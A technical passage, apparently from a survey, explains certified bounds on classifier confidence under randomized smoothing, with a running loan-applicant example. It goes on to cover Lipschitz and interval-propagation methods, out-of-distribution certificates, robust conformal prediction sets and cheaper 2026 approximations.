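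Kumar and colleagues use this information one threshold at a time. Let $q(s)$ be the share of noisy copies of $x$ whose score is at least $s$. Each copy's score either reaches $s$ or does not, so the argument for votes applies. Among noisy copies of $x+\gamma$, the share whose score is at least $s$ is between $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q(s)) - R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q(s)) + R/\sigma)$.

To get from these shares to an average score, choose thresholds $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_J$ between 0 and 1, and write $q_j$ for $q(s_j)$. For the lower limit, round every score down to the nearest threshold, or to 0 if it lies below all of them. The rounded score starts at 0 and gains $s_j - s_{j-1}$ for each threshold that the original score reaches, with $s_0 = 0$. Replacing each share by its smallest possible value gives

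$$\bar f_k(x+\gamma) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} (s_j - s_{j-1})\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_j) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

For the upper limit, round every score up. A score below $s_1$ counts as $s_1$, and each threshold reached adds $s_{j+1} - s_j$, with $s_{J+1} = 1$:

$$\bar f_k(x+\gamma) \;\le\; s_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} (s_{j+1} - s_j)\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_j) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

The lower limit for the applicant with scores of 0.6 and 1.0 uses thresholds at those two values. All copies score at least 0.6, and that share stays at 1 because $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite. Half the copies score 1.0, and at $R = \sigma$ that share can fall to $\Phi(-1) = 0.16$. The lower limit is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.66.

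The upper limit needs a single threshold just above 0.6. Half the copies reach it, and that share can rise to $\Phi(1) = 0.84$, so the upper limit is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.94. If the threshold were exactly 0.6, every copy would reach it, and rounding up would turn all the scores into 1.

Emde and colleagues omit the first term, $s_1$, from the upper limit. As printed, their formula gives 0.34 for this applicant, which is below the unaltered application's average of 0.8. The formula above, from the 2020 paper, is correct.

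The table gives both pairs of limits for this applicant at several distances.

| $R/\sigma$ | Lower, mean-only | Lower, distribution-based | Upper, distribution-based | Upper, mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The lender's break-even interest rate for the applicant is 25% before any change. At $R = \sigma$, the mean-only bound allows rates from 3.4% to 129%, while the distribution-based bound allows 6.8% to 51%. The distribution-based bound also guarantees that the label stays the same, because its lower limit on confidence is above one half.

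The bounds apply to the average score of one fixed class. The lower bound is always a lower bound on the smoothed confidence, because the confidence is the largest class average. The upper bound applies to the confidence only while that class has the largest average, which is guaranteed if its lower bound exceeds one half.

### How tight the distribution-based bound is

Kumar and colleagues proved that nobody can improve these limits without knowing more than the shares at the chosen thresholds. In the worst case for the lower limit, the score drops in steps along the direction of the perturbation, from 1 through each threshold down to 0. For the applicant above, the worst-case base classifier scores 1.0 on one side of a flat boundary through $x$ and 0.6 on the other. Moving the application by $\sigma$ away from the 1.0 side leaves 16% of the copies on that side, so the average score over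 all copies is 0.66. Moving it by $\sigma$ in the opposite direction gives an average of 0.94.

With very fine thresholds and exact shares, the distribution-based bound is never looser than the mean-only bound. The lower sum becomes an integral over all thresholds:

$$\int_0^1 \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q(s)) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) ds$$

The function $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) - R/\sigma)$ is convex in $q$, and the average of $q(s)$ over all thresholds is the mean score $p$. By Jensen's inequality, the integral is therefore at least the mean-only limit. The gap between the two bounds is largest when the scores cluster together and disappears when every score is 0 or 1, because $q(s)$ is then the same at every threshold.

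Coarse thresholds can lose much of this advantage. With thresholds at 0.5 and 0.9 instead of 0.6 and 1.0, the applicant's lower limit drops from 0.66 to 0.56, because rounding lowers every score by 0.1. Kumar and colleagues avoid most of this loss by sorting the sampled scores and taking thresholds from them so that each interval holds the same number of scores, since evenly spaced thresholds would leave many intervals empty. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) applies both bounds to another kind of score and notes that combining the two constraints gives a provably tighter bound. The combination helps because the mean restores some of the information that rounding removes.

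Only the last step of the proof depends on Gaussian noise. The version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma that Kumar and colleagues use also works for other noise distributions, though the worst regions may no longer be half-spaces.

### Correcting for a finite sample

The lender has to estimate the averages and shares in these bounds by sampling, as with vote shares, so the bounds need a correction for sampling error. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which still uses the formula $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) \pm R/\sigma)$, calls this correction essential.

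For the mean-only bound, Kumar and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. If $\hat p$ is the average over $n$ noisy copies, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$

$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

For 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the correction is 0.0059. This reduces a sampled average of 0.9 to 0.894, and the lower limit at $R = \sigma$ from 0.61 to 0.60.

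The distribution-based bound needs a correction at every threshold. In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that the sampled shares stay close to the true shares at all thresholds at once, and in 1990 Pascal Massart found the best constant. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, no sampled share differs from the true one by more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

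Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.0062, which is nearly the same as Hoeffding's correction, and it does not grow with the number of thresholds. Because the guarantee covers every threshold, Kumar and colleagues can also choose their thresholds after seeing the scores.

In the running example, all sampled copies reach 0.6 and half reach 1.0. After the correction, the lender can rely on shares of only 0.9938 and 0.4938. At $R = \sigma$ these fall to 0.934 and 0.155, so the lower limit is 0.6 × 0.934 + 0.4 × 0.155 = 0.62, down from 0.66. The upper limit remains 0.94 to two decimals.

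The lower limit loses more because the correction allows 0.6% of the noise cloud to have a score of 0. In the worst case, all of those points lie in the direction of the perturbation, and after a shift of $\sigma$ they make up 6.6% of the cloud. The upper limit does not have this problem here because half the scores are already at the maximum of 1.

#### The flat classifier

The correction also changes the result for a flat classifier, an extreme case in which every input gets the same score and no perturbation can change the confidence. The distribution-based bound certifies an infinite radius for this classifier only if the lender knows the distribution of scores exactly. Suppose the score for "repay" is always 0.6 and the lender wants the average to stay above 0.5. The mean-only bound certifies a radius of $0.25\,\sigma$. If the lender knows that all copies reach 0.6, the share of copies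 that do so stays at 1 for any $R$, so the distribution-based lower limit is 0.6 at every distance.

A sample can never establish that a share is exactly 1. If all 100,000 copies score 0.6, the corrected share is 0.9938, and the lower limit becomes

$$0.6\;\Phi\!\left(2.50 - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above 0.5 only up to $R = 1.54\,\sigma$, which is 0.38 at $\sigma = 0.25$. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to $1.92\,\sigma$.

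The correction has the same width at every threshold, so it is wider than necessary when the sample is unanimous. If the lender had fixed a single threshold of 0.6 in advance, it could have used the Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.99993 instead of 0.9938. The certified radius would then be $2.84\,\sigma$, or 0.71 at $\sigma = 0.25$, which is still finite.

#### What the probability covers

For each input, the corrected limits are proven to hold with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ over the random sample. One application of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers the lower and upper limits together. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans with $\alpha = 0.001$, the expected number of applicants with at least one wrong limit is at most ten.

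As with votes, it is safest to choose the class from one set of noisy copies and compute its bounds from another. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) does this when bounding an average softmax score with a corrected distribution like the one in Kumar and colleagues' paper.

The limits apply to the exact smoothed confidence, but a deployed classifier reports an estimate from samples. If the lender uses 100 copies to score the applicant with scores of 0.6 and 1.0, this estimate has a standard error of 0.02. It can fall outside the certified interval by chance, particularly at small radii, where the interval is narrow.

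### From a confidence threshold to a radius

The lender may want to know how much tampering an applicant's confidence can withstand before it drops below a chosen level $c$. For the mean-only bound, solving for $R$ gives the answer directly:

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(c)\right)$$

With $c = 1/2$, this is the shortened radius formula for votes, with an average score in place of a vote share.

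The distribution-based limit is a sum of several terms, so in general it has no such solution. But it falls steadily as $R$ grows, which allows a binary search. The search starts with an interval known to contain the answer, evaluates the limit at the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the answer, and repeats.

For the applicant with scores of 0.6 and 1.0, with the sampling correction and $c = 0.7$, the limit is above 0.7 at $R = 0$ and 0.62 at $R = \sigma$, so the certified radius lies between 0 and $\sigma$. The first two midpoints, $0.5\,\sigma$ and $0.75\,\sigma$, give limits of 0.708 and 0.665, so the radius lies between them. After ten halvings, the search finds a radius of $0.545\,\sigma$, accurate to within $0.001\,\sigma$. This is 0.14 at $\sigma = 0.25$, whereas the mean-only formula certifies less than 0.08 even without a sampling correction. Each step reuses the sampled scores,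 so the search takes almost no time compared with running the network on 100,000 noisy copies.

### The margin as a second measure

Kumar and colleagues also certified a second measure of confidence, the margin. It is the lead of a class over its strongest rival:

$$m_k(x) = f_k(x) - \max_{i \ne k} f_i(x)$$

The margin lies between −1 and 1, and smoothing replaces it with its average over the noise, $\bar m_k(x)$. If the average margin of a class is positive, that class must have the highest average score. The reason is that in each noisy copy, the lead over any particular rival is at least as large as the lead over the strongest one. The same therefore holds for the averages:

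$$\bar f_k(x) - \bar f_i(x) \ge \bar m_k(x) \quad \text{for every } i \ne k$$

To use the bounds, we rescale the margin to run from 0 to 1, apply the formulas and scale back. For a measure that runs from $a$ to $b$ and has mean $e$, the mean-only limits are

$$a + (b-a)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{e-a}{b-a}\right) \mp \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

With two classes the margin is $2f_k - 1$, so it gives the lender no new information. With many classes the margin can certify a label when the score cannot. Suppose the leading class scores 0.45 on every noisy copy of a photograph and no rival exceeds 0.10. The score alone doesn't guarantee first place, because a rival could hold the other 0.55, but the margin is at least 0.35 on every copy. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 copies, the mean-only bound guarantees a positive average margin up to a radius of 0.11, and the distribution-based bound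 does so up to 0.46.

The average margin can be smaller than the leading class's lead in average score when different rivals come second in different copies. If the leading class always scores 0.40 and two rivals swap scores of 0.35 and 0.25 from copy to copy, the margin is 0.05 on every copy, but each rival trails by 0.10 on average.

According to Kumar and colleagues, margins tend to be more concentrated than scores and so produce tighter certificates, but scores are easier to interpret. A lender can use the margin to help certify a label, but can't treat it as a default probability when pricing a loan.

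### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Kumar and colleagues reused Cohen and colleagues' networks, a 110-layer one for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, with $\sigma$ set to 0.25 and 0.50. They took 100,000 noisy copies of each image and set $\alpha = 0.001$. They plotted certified accuracy against radius for several cutoffs, counting an image only if its certified score or margin stayed above the cutoff.

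The distribution-based bound produced significantly higher certified accuracy than the mean-only bound on both datasets, for example at a radius of 0.25. With the cutoff at zero, the margin did slightly better than the average score. Even with the best possible estimate of the mean, the mean-only bound could not beat the distribution-based bound in most cases.

The sampling correction puts a ceiling on these results for any network. Even if the network gives the right class a score of 1.0 on every noisy copy, the corrected share is 0.9938 at every threshold, and the lower limit is at most $\Phi(2.50 - R/\sigma)$. For $\sigma = 0.25$ this gives:

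| Radius | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence that the bound can guarantee | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

At $\sigma = 0.50$, the same values apply at twice the radius. Kumar and colleagues advise choosing $\sigma$ in proportion to the radius to be certified. Short radii need less noise, and the scores then vary less from copy to copy, which makes the limits tighter.

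One reviewer fairly objected that the experiments show the distribution-based bound beating the mean-only bound when both use scores, but don't show that scores certify labels better than votes do. Either method can certify the larger radius. The flat classifier with a constant score of 0.6 gets unanimous votes, which certify its label up to a radius of 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$, while its scores certify only 0.38. But if 55% of an applicant's copies favour "repay" with confidence 0.99 and the other 45% favour "default" with confidence 0.51, the vote is close and certifies a radius of just 0.03. The scores certify 0.32, because the copies that favour "default" barely do so.

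### Widths of the certified intervals

Kumar and colleagues derived upper bounds but used only the lower ones in their experiments, because they wanted to guarantee that confidence stays high. Work on calibration needs both, since overconfidence and underconfidence are both errors. Neither bound guarantees calibration, as Kumar and colleagues warn.

Emde and colleagues later measured the distance between the two limits under both bounds, using Cohen and colleagues' networks on 500 random test images from CIFAR-10. The distribution-based intervals were narrower at every noise level and radius they tested. For the applicant with scores of 0.6 and 1.0, at $R = \sigma$ with 100,000 copies and all corrections, the mean-only interval runs from 0.43 to 0.97, a width of 0.54, and the distribution-based interval runs from 0.62 to 0.94, a width of 0.32.

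They also found that networks with stronger smoothing had narrower intervals. This follows from the formulas, in which the limits depend on the radius only through $R/\sigma$. For an average score of 0.8 and a radius of 0.25, the exact mean-only interval is 0.53 wide at $\sigma = 0.25$, 0.28 wide at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.14 wide at $\sigma = 1$. The extra noise also lowers accuracy.

Emde and colleagues used mean-only limits in their first calibration experiments and distribution-based limits when they compared training methods. The results of the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable, because wider limits on confidence allow a larger worst-case calibration error for the same network.

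## 2020 to 2026: other ways to bound confidence, and prediction sets built on them

The noise-based limits hold for every base classifier, so they must allow for the worst one, and computing them can take 100,000 runs of the network per input. Researchers have since narrowed the limits by using information about the particular network. They have also found methods that do without most of the noise, although those that need the least computation give weaker guarantees.

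### Base classifiers that cannot jump

In the worst case behind the mean-only bound, the base classifier's score jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary. If a network's score is $L$-Lipschitz, it cannot do this, because it needs a distance of at least $1/L$ to climb from 0 to 1. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* works out how much this helps. The worst case becomes a ramp of width $1/L$. If the ramp starts to climb at position $s_0$ relative to $x$, the average score around $x$ is

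$$p = 1 - L\int_{s_0}^{s_0+1/L} \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right) ds$$

Solving this equation for $s_0$ fixes the position of the ramp. The smoothed score at $x$ can then be no steeper than

$$L\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_0+1/L}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_0}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

The theorem covers any Lipschitz score between 0 and 1, so it applies to an averaged confidence. It does not apply to votes, because a vote jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. The paper uses the theorem only to compute radii for labels, but a limit on confidence follows if we add up the slope limit along the perturbation:

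$$\bar f_k(x+\gamma) \;\ge\; 1 - L\int_{s_0+R}^{s_0+R+1/L} \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right) ds$$

Replacing $R$ by $-R$ gives the upper limit. For an applicant with an average "repay" score of 0.9, and with $\sigma$ and $R$ both 0.25, the limits are:

| What the lender knows | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average score only | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Average score and $L = 4$ | 0.63 | 0.99 |
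| Average score and $L = 1$ | 0.73 | 0.98 |

$L = 1$ without the noise argument would give a lower limit of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, so combining the two gives a tighter limit than using either alone.

It is hard to prove an $L$ small enough to improve on the mean-only bound. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid $L$ for the whole network, but for a 110-layer network trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ the product is about three trillion, which is too large to help. A gradient search near the inputs found a steepest slope of only 25 for the same network, but this is an estimate, because a better search might find a steeper slope. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the product was 6 and the search found 4.8.

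The paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 used estimated slopes, so the resulting radii are also estimates and do not prove anything about a particular image. These radii brought certified accuracy closer to the accuracy measured under attack.

### Intervals carried through the network

Interval bound propagation uses no noise and no sampling. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for every number in the input, then computes limits for the output of each layer in turn. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$, adds constants $b$ and sets negative results to zero. Write $W^+$ for the positive weights and $W^-$ for the negative ones. If the inputs lie between $\underline v$ and $\overline v$, the outputs lie between

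$$\underline h = \max(0,\; W^+\underline v + W^-\overline v + b) \quad\text{and}\quad \overline h = \max(0,\; W^+\overline v + W^-\underline v + b)$$

A tiny version of the lender's network has two inputs and two hidden units. The applicant can change each input by up to 0.1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

| Quantity | Unaltered | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
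| $h_1 = \max(0,\,2x_1 - x_2)$ | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| $h_2 = \max(0,\,2x_2 - x_1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Raw score for "repay", $2h_1 + h_2$ | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Raw score for "default", $0.5h_1$ | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Difference, $1.5h_1 + h_2$ | 2.4 | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| Confidence in "repay" | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.950 |

The last row applies the softmax to the difference between the two raw scores, so the upper limit is $1/(1+e^{-2.95}) = 0.950$. For $K$ classes, let $u_{kj}$ be the upper limit on $s_k - s_j$, with $u_{kk} = 0$. Then

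$$f_k(x+\gamma) \le \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kj}}}$$

and lower limits on the differences give a lower limit on the score in the same way. It matters that the calculation bounds the differences directly. If the lender combined the separate limits on the two raw scores, it would pair a high $h_1$ in one with a low $h_1$ in the other, and the interval would widen to between 0.839 and 0.963.

Even the narrower interval is slightly too wide, because the confidence actually ranges from 0.883 to 0.945. The calculation treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could vary independently, but $h_1$ reaches its minimum only when $x_2$ is 0.5, and $h_2$ is then 0.1 rather than 0. In a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer, so researchers usually train the network to keep its intervals narrow.

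The limits are certain, with no sampling error to correct for. Getting them usually means lower accuracy and less choice of network. Cullen and colleagues add that the time and memory needed grow with the size of the model.

### Networks with a built-in slope limit

Some networks have a small Lipschitz constant by design. Their layers constrain the weights so that no output can change by more than the distance the input moves. One run of such a network on the unaltered input is enough to bound its scores at any ℓ2 radius.

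Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, convert each raw score $s$ to a number between 0 and 1 with the function $1/(1+e^{-(s-b)/T})$, where $b$ and $T$ are constants. Unlike softmax outputs, these scores need not add up to 1 across the classes. With $T = 0.1$, a raw score 0.22 above $b$ gives a final score of 0.90. At a radius of 0.02, the raw score stays between 0.20 and 0.24 above $b$, so the final score stays between 0.88 and 0.92. Massena and colleagues use a simpler limit based on the function's maximum slope, $1/(4T) = 2.5$, which means the final score can move by at most $2.5 \times 0.02 = 0.05$.

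The constraints limit what the network can learn. According to a comparison in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the best network of this kind from 2026 has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at radius 0.14. A smoothed 50-layer network reaches 56.1%, but needs 2,000 runs per image.

### Upper limits on confidence for unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can be confidently wrong about an input that belongs to none of its classes. For example, a loan model trained on salaried workers might assign high confidence to its prediction for a farming cooperative's application. The classifier should report low confidence on such inputs, so the useful guarantee is an upper bound on confidence.

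Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used interval bounds to certify an upper limit on a classifier's confidence over a whole ℓ∞ ball. They trained the classifier on its usual images and, at the same time, on 50 million other photographs, for which the training lowered this limit. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 received a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its ten classes. The certificate proved that the network's confidence stayed below 22.7% for every change of up to 0.01 to each number in the image. Complete uncertainty across ten classes would be 10%.

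To measure the method across a dataset, they computed the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. The table gives this chance in percent for unaltered images, for unfamiliar images under attack, and for unfamiliar images assigned their certified upper limits on confidence.

| Training | Unfamiliar images | Radius (ℓ∞) | Unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed |
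|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| MNIST digits, certified | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |

The attack and the certificate confine the true worst case to a small range for CIFAR-10, but for the letters that range covers almost all possible values. The strongest result was for a network trained on photographs of house numbers, with a guaranteed figure of 97.3% against CIFAR-100.

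The certified CIFAR-10 network was 90.1% accurate, the same as the ordinary one. Networks trained with interval methods to be robust on familiar images were only 71.2% accurate, at a slightly smaller radius. Proving low confidence on strange inputs appears to conflict less with accuracy than proving stable labels on ordinary ones. There was still a trade-off, because the 50 million photographs included some from CIFAR-10's own classes. When Bitterwolf and colleagues penalized the certified limit on all the photographs, the figure for unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 70.0%, so they applied the penalty only to the 80% with the lowest limits. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), a follow-up, reports certified upper limits with almost no loss in accuracy or ordinary detection.

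#### Uncertainty scores and the median

Some models report their uncertainty separately from their confidence. A Dirichlet-based model outputs a distribution over class probabilities, and a wide distribution indicates that the input is unlike the training data. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked and certified four such models. For the certificates, they used a threshold on the uncertainty score to label each input "familiar" or "unfamiliar", then applied ordinary vote-based smoothing.

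Each model tended to be robust on either familiar or unfamiliar images, but not both. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a model called PostNet provably kept the right answer for 99.3% of unfamiliar images but only 23.6% of familiar ones. Certificates also proved that many wrong answers were stable, and robust training did not consistently reduce the number of such answers.

A threshold discards most of the information in the score. Kumar and colleagues' bounds on averages need a score with a fixed range, but some uncertainty scores can be arbitrarily large or small. Median smoothing takes the median score over the noisy copies, and its bounds hold whatever the range of the score. The argument for votes shows that if 84% of the copies of $x$ score above some value, at least half still do after a shift of $\sigma$. So for $R = \sigma$ the new median lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original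 scores, and in general between the percentiles $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(R/\sigma)$.

### Prediction sets that keep their coverage

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose the lender has 99 past loans with known outcomes that it did not use for training. For each loan, it records the score the model gave the true outcome. The tenth-lowest of these scores is the cutoff, and a new applicant's set contains every label that scores at least that much. If the cutoff is 0.40, an applicant with scores of 0.9 for "repay" and 0.1 for the other label gets the set {repay}, and one with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels.

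The true outcome of a new loan is then in its set with probability at least 90%. The proof requires only that the new loan and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 would have been equally likely. An applicant who alters the application breaks this assumption.

Limits on the scores restore the coverage guarantee. The lender computes the highest score each label could have within radius $R$ of the application it received, and includes the label if that score reaches the cutoff. Because the honest application lies within this radius, the new set contains every label in the honest application's prediction set, so coverage stays at 90% or more.

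Wider limits produce larger sets. The earlier applicant's noisy copies score 0.6 or 1.0 for "repay", with an average of 0.8, so the average for "default" is 0.2. At $R = \sigma$, the mean-only bound allows "default" to reach 0.56, so the set includes both labels and rules out neither. The distribution-based bound, with the correction for 100,000 copies, allows only 0.38, so the set remains {repay}.

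Research followed the same path. Gendler and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 with the mean-only bound. As Massena and colleagues recount, they did not correct for sampling error, so their sets were estimates until a 2024 version called RSCP+ added the correction. Also in 2024, *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* moved to the distribution-based bound. Massena and colleagues then replaced smoothing with Lipschitz networks, and compared the last two approaches on ImageNet at radius 0.02 with a coverage target of 90%:

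| Method | Average set size (of 1,000 classes) | Measured coverage | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-based bound, 1,024 noisy copies | 1,000 | 100% | 7.92 s |
| Lipschitz network | 111 | 97.4% | 0.012 s |

A set of all 1,000 classes tells the user nothing about the label. The small sample is probably a large part of the reason smoothing produces such sets. With 1,024 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the correction to each share of scores is about 0.06, and the cutoff can easily be lower than that with so many classes. The two rows also come from different networks. The comparison therefore shows how smoothing performs with a small sample, not the best that the distribution-based bound can do. The Lipschitz network's sets are valid but still large, and their 97.4% coverage shows that they contain more labels than the target requires.

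A user who wants small prediction sets can keep the ordinary ones and bound how far an attack could lower their coverage. Gendler and colleagues and the 2024 paper both offered such a guarantee, but Massena and colleagues found a mistake in the proofs, similar to testing a model on its own training data. Their version checks, for each input in a fresh evaluation set, whether the true label would stay in the ordinary set under every perturbation within a given radius. If this holds for 4,600 of 5,000 inputs, coverage under attack is at least about 90%, with a one in 10,000 chance that this bound is false. The guarantee holds for all radii at once.

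*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, a 2026 conference paper, attacks the calibration inputs that set the cutoff as well as the test inputs. Coverage then rises or falls steadily with the strength of the calibration attack, so the user can choose a strength that keeps coverage close to its target.

#### Coverage is not calibration

Guaranteed coverage does not make a model's confidence correct. If the lender doubles the difference between the two raw scores for every applicant, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.99, and a model that was well calibrated becomes badly overconfident. The conformal sets do not change, because the cutoff moves with the scores.

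Coverage is also an average over all inputs. A lender's prediction sets could cover the true outcome for 95% of salaried applicants but only 75% of self-employed ones, and still reach 90% overall if a quarter of applicants are self-employed. A set such as {repay} does not give the lender the default probability it needs to price a loan.

### Fewer samples, weaker guarantees

Three proposals from 2026 avoid most of the sampling that smoothing requires. All of them certify labels and none gives limits on confidence.

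#### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once and approximate its response to noise as linear. Under this approximation, the raw scores follow a Gaussian distribution. They convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities and draw 100,000 samples from it, which takes far less time than running the network on noisy copies of the input. In the usual radius formula, they then replace the vote share with the share of samples in which the leading class has the highest probability.

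On CIFAR-10, the time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds, and on ImageNet it fell from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. For one network on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds, a 494-fold speedup.

Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee, but their statistical limit covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real smoothed classifier. They bound this difference only when the spread of the raw scores is small, and the bound contains a constant that they never compute. The radius does not account for this difference.

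Their own results suggest that the difference is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at $\sigma = 0.5$ and radius 0, ordinary sampling certifies 8.4% of images and the new method certifies 85.4%. Ordinary sampling measures the smoothed classifier directly, so the new method seems to be describing something other than that classifier. Noise of this strength moves an image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28, and a deep network is unlikely to be close to linear over that distance, so the new method's radii are best read as estimates.

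#### Surrogate estimators

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the vote share from the unaltered input. They classify 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and train the second network on the resulting shares. On a separate set of inputs, they measure how much its predictions exceed the sampled shares and choose an offset large enough to cover the excess on most of those inputs. If the network predicts a share of 0.93 and the offset is 0.05, the certificate uses 0.88, which gives a radius of 0.29 at $\sigma = 0.25$.

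The method replaces 10,000 runs with one, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls only from 70.9% to 70.3%. Because of the preparation, it needs less total computation than ordinary sampling only after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs. Compared with methods that stop sampling early on easy images, it needs less only after about 200,000 inputs.

In their main results, Park and colleagues allowed a failure rate of 25% for both their own method and ordinary sampling, while Cohen and colleagues had allowed 0.1%. Sampling limits the chance of a false certificate for each input, whereas the surrogate's rate is an average over inputs, so its failures may be concentrated on one kind of applicant. The offset is valid only for inputs like those used to choose it, and an application that someone has already altered may differ from them. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier's label, so the second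 network could still change its own answer within the radius.

#### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the certificate with a test that runs the network only once. The test adds noise to the input and approves the label if its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the user runs the full certificate on a few hundred typical inputs. Only inputs that fail the certificate can be falsely approved, so the user picks the lowest threshold at which the test rarely approves them.

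The threshold guarantees that at most 5% of future inputs will both be approved and have a label that a perturbation has flipped. Unlike the surrogate's guarantee, this one also holds for inputs that an attacker has altered within the radius. The proof applies the mean-only bound to the error rate itself. To keep the error rate below 5% at radius $R$, the threshold must keep it below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - R/\sigma)$ on unaltered inputs. The table shows the effect for a 50-layer network on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$.

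| Radius | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate allowed when setting the threshold | 5.0% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| Images certified by sampling | 78.8% | 70.1% | 64.9% | 54.7% | 45.5% |
| Images approved by the cheap test | 72.9% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 29.0% | none |

At radius 0.75, no threshold works. The procedure always adds one error to its count as a safety margin, so with 500 inputs it cannot establish an error rate below 0.2%. A version that samples heavily while setting the threshold reaches this radius with a larger network. It approves 38.9% of images, compared with the 59.8% that full sampling certifies.

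The test takes one run of the network instead of 1,950. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies of the image, so the whole procedure takes 51 runs instead of 2,000, a reduction by a factor of 39. If the user also runs the full certificate on every image that the test rejects, the share of images certified at radius 0.14 rises back to 72%, but the reduction shrinks to a factor of 2.4.

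As with the surrogate, the 5% is an average, so the rate for a rare class can be higher. The paper suggests using the test where occasional errors are tolerable, such as screening large datasets or choosing which inputs to run the computationally intensive certificate on.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argued in 2025 that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Part of their case is that a certified label can be wrong and that a certificate cannot reveal tampering. They also object to how researchers present the results. A manager who hears that a model has a "guarantee" against attacks may drop other protections, although the guarantee covers only one kind of change to the input, up to a fixed size.

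A certificate for one norm can be narrow. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by just two brightness levels can move the image outside a certified ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25.

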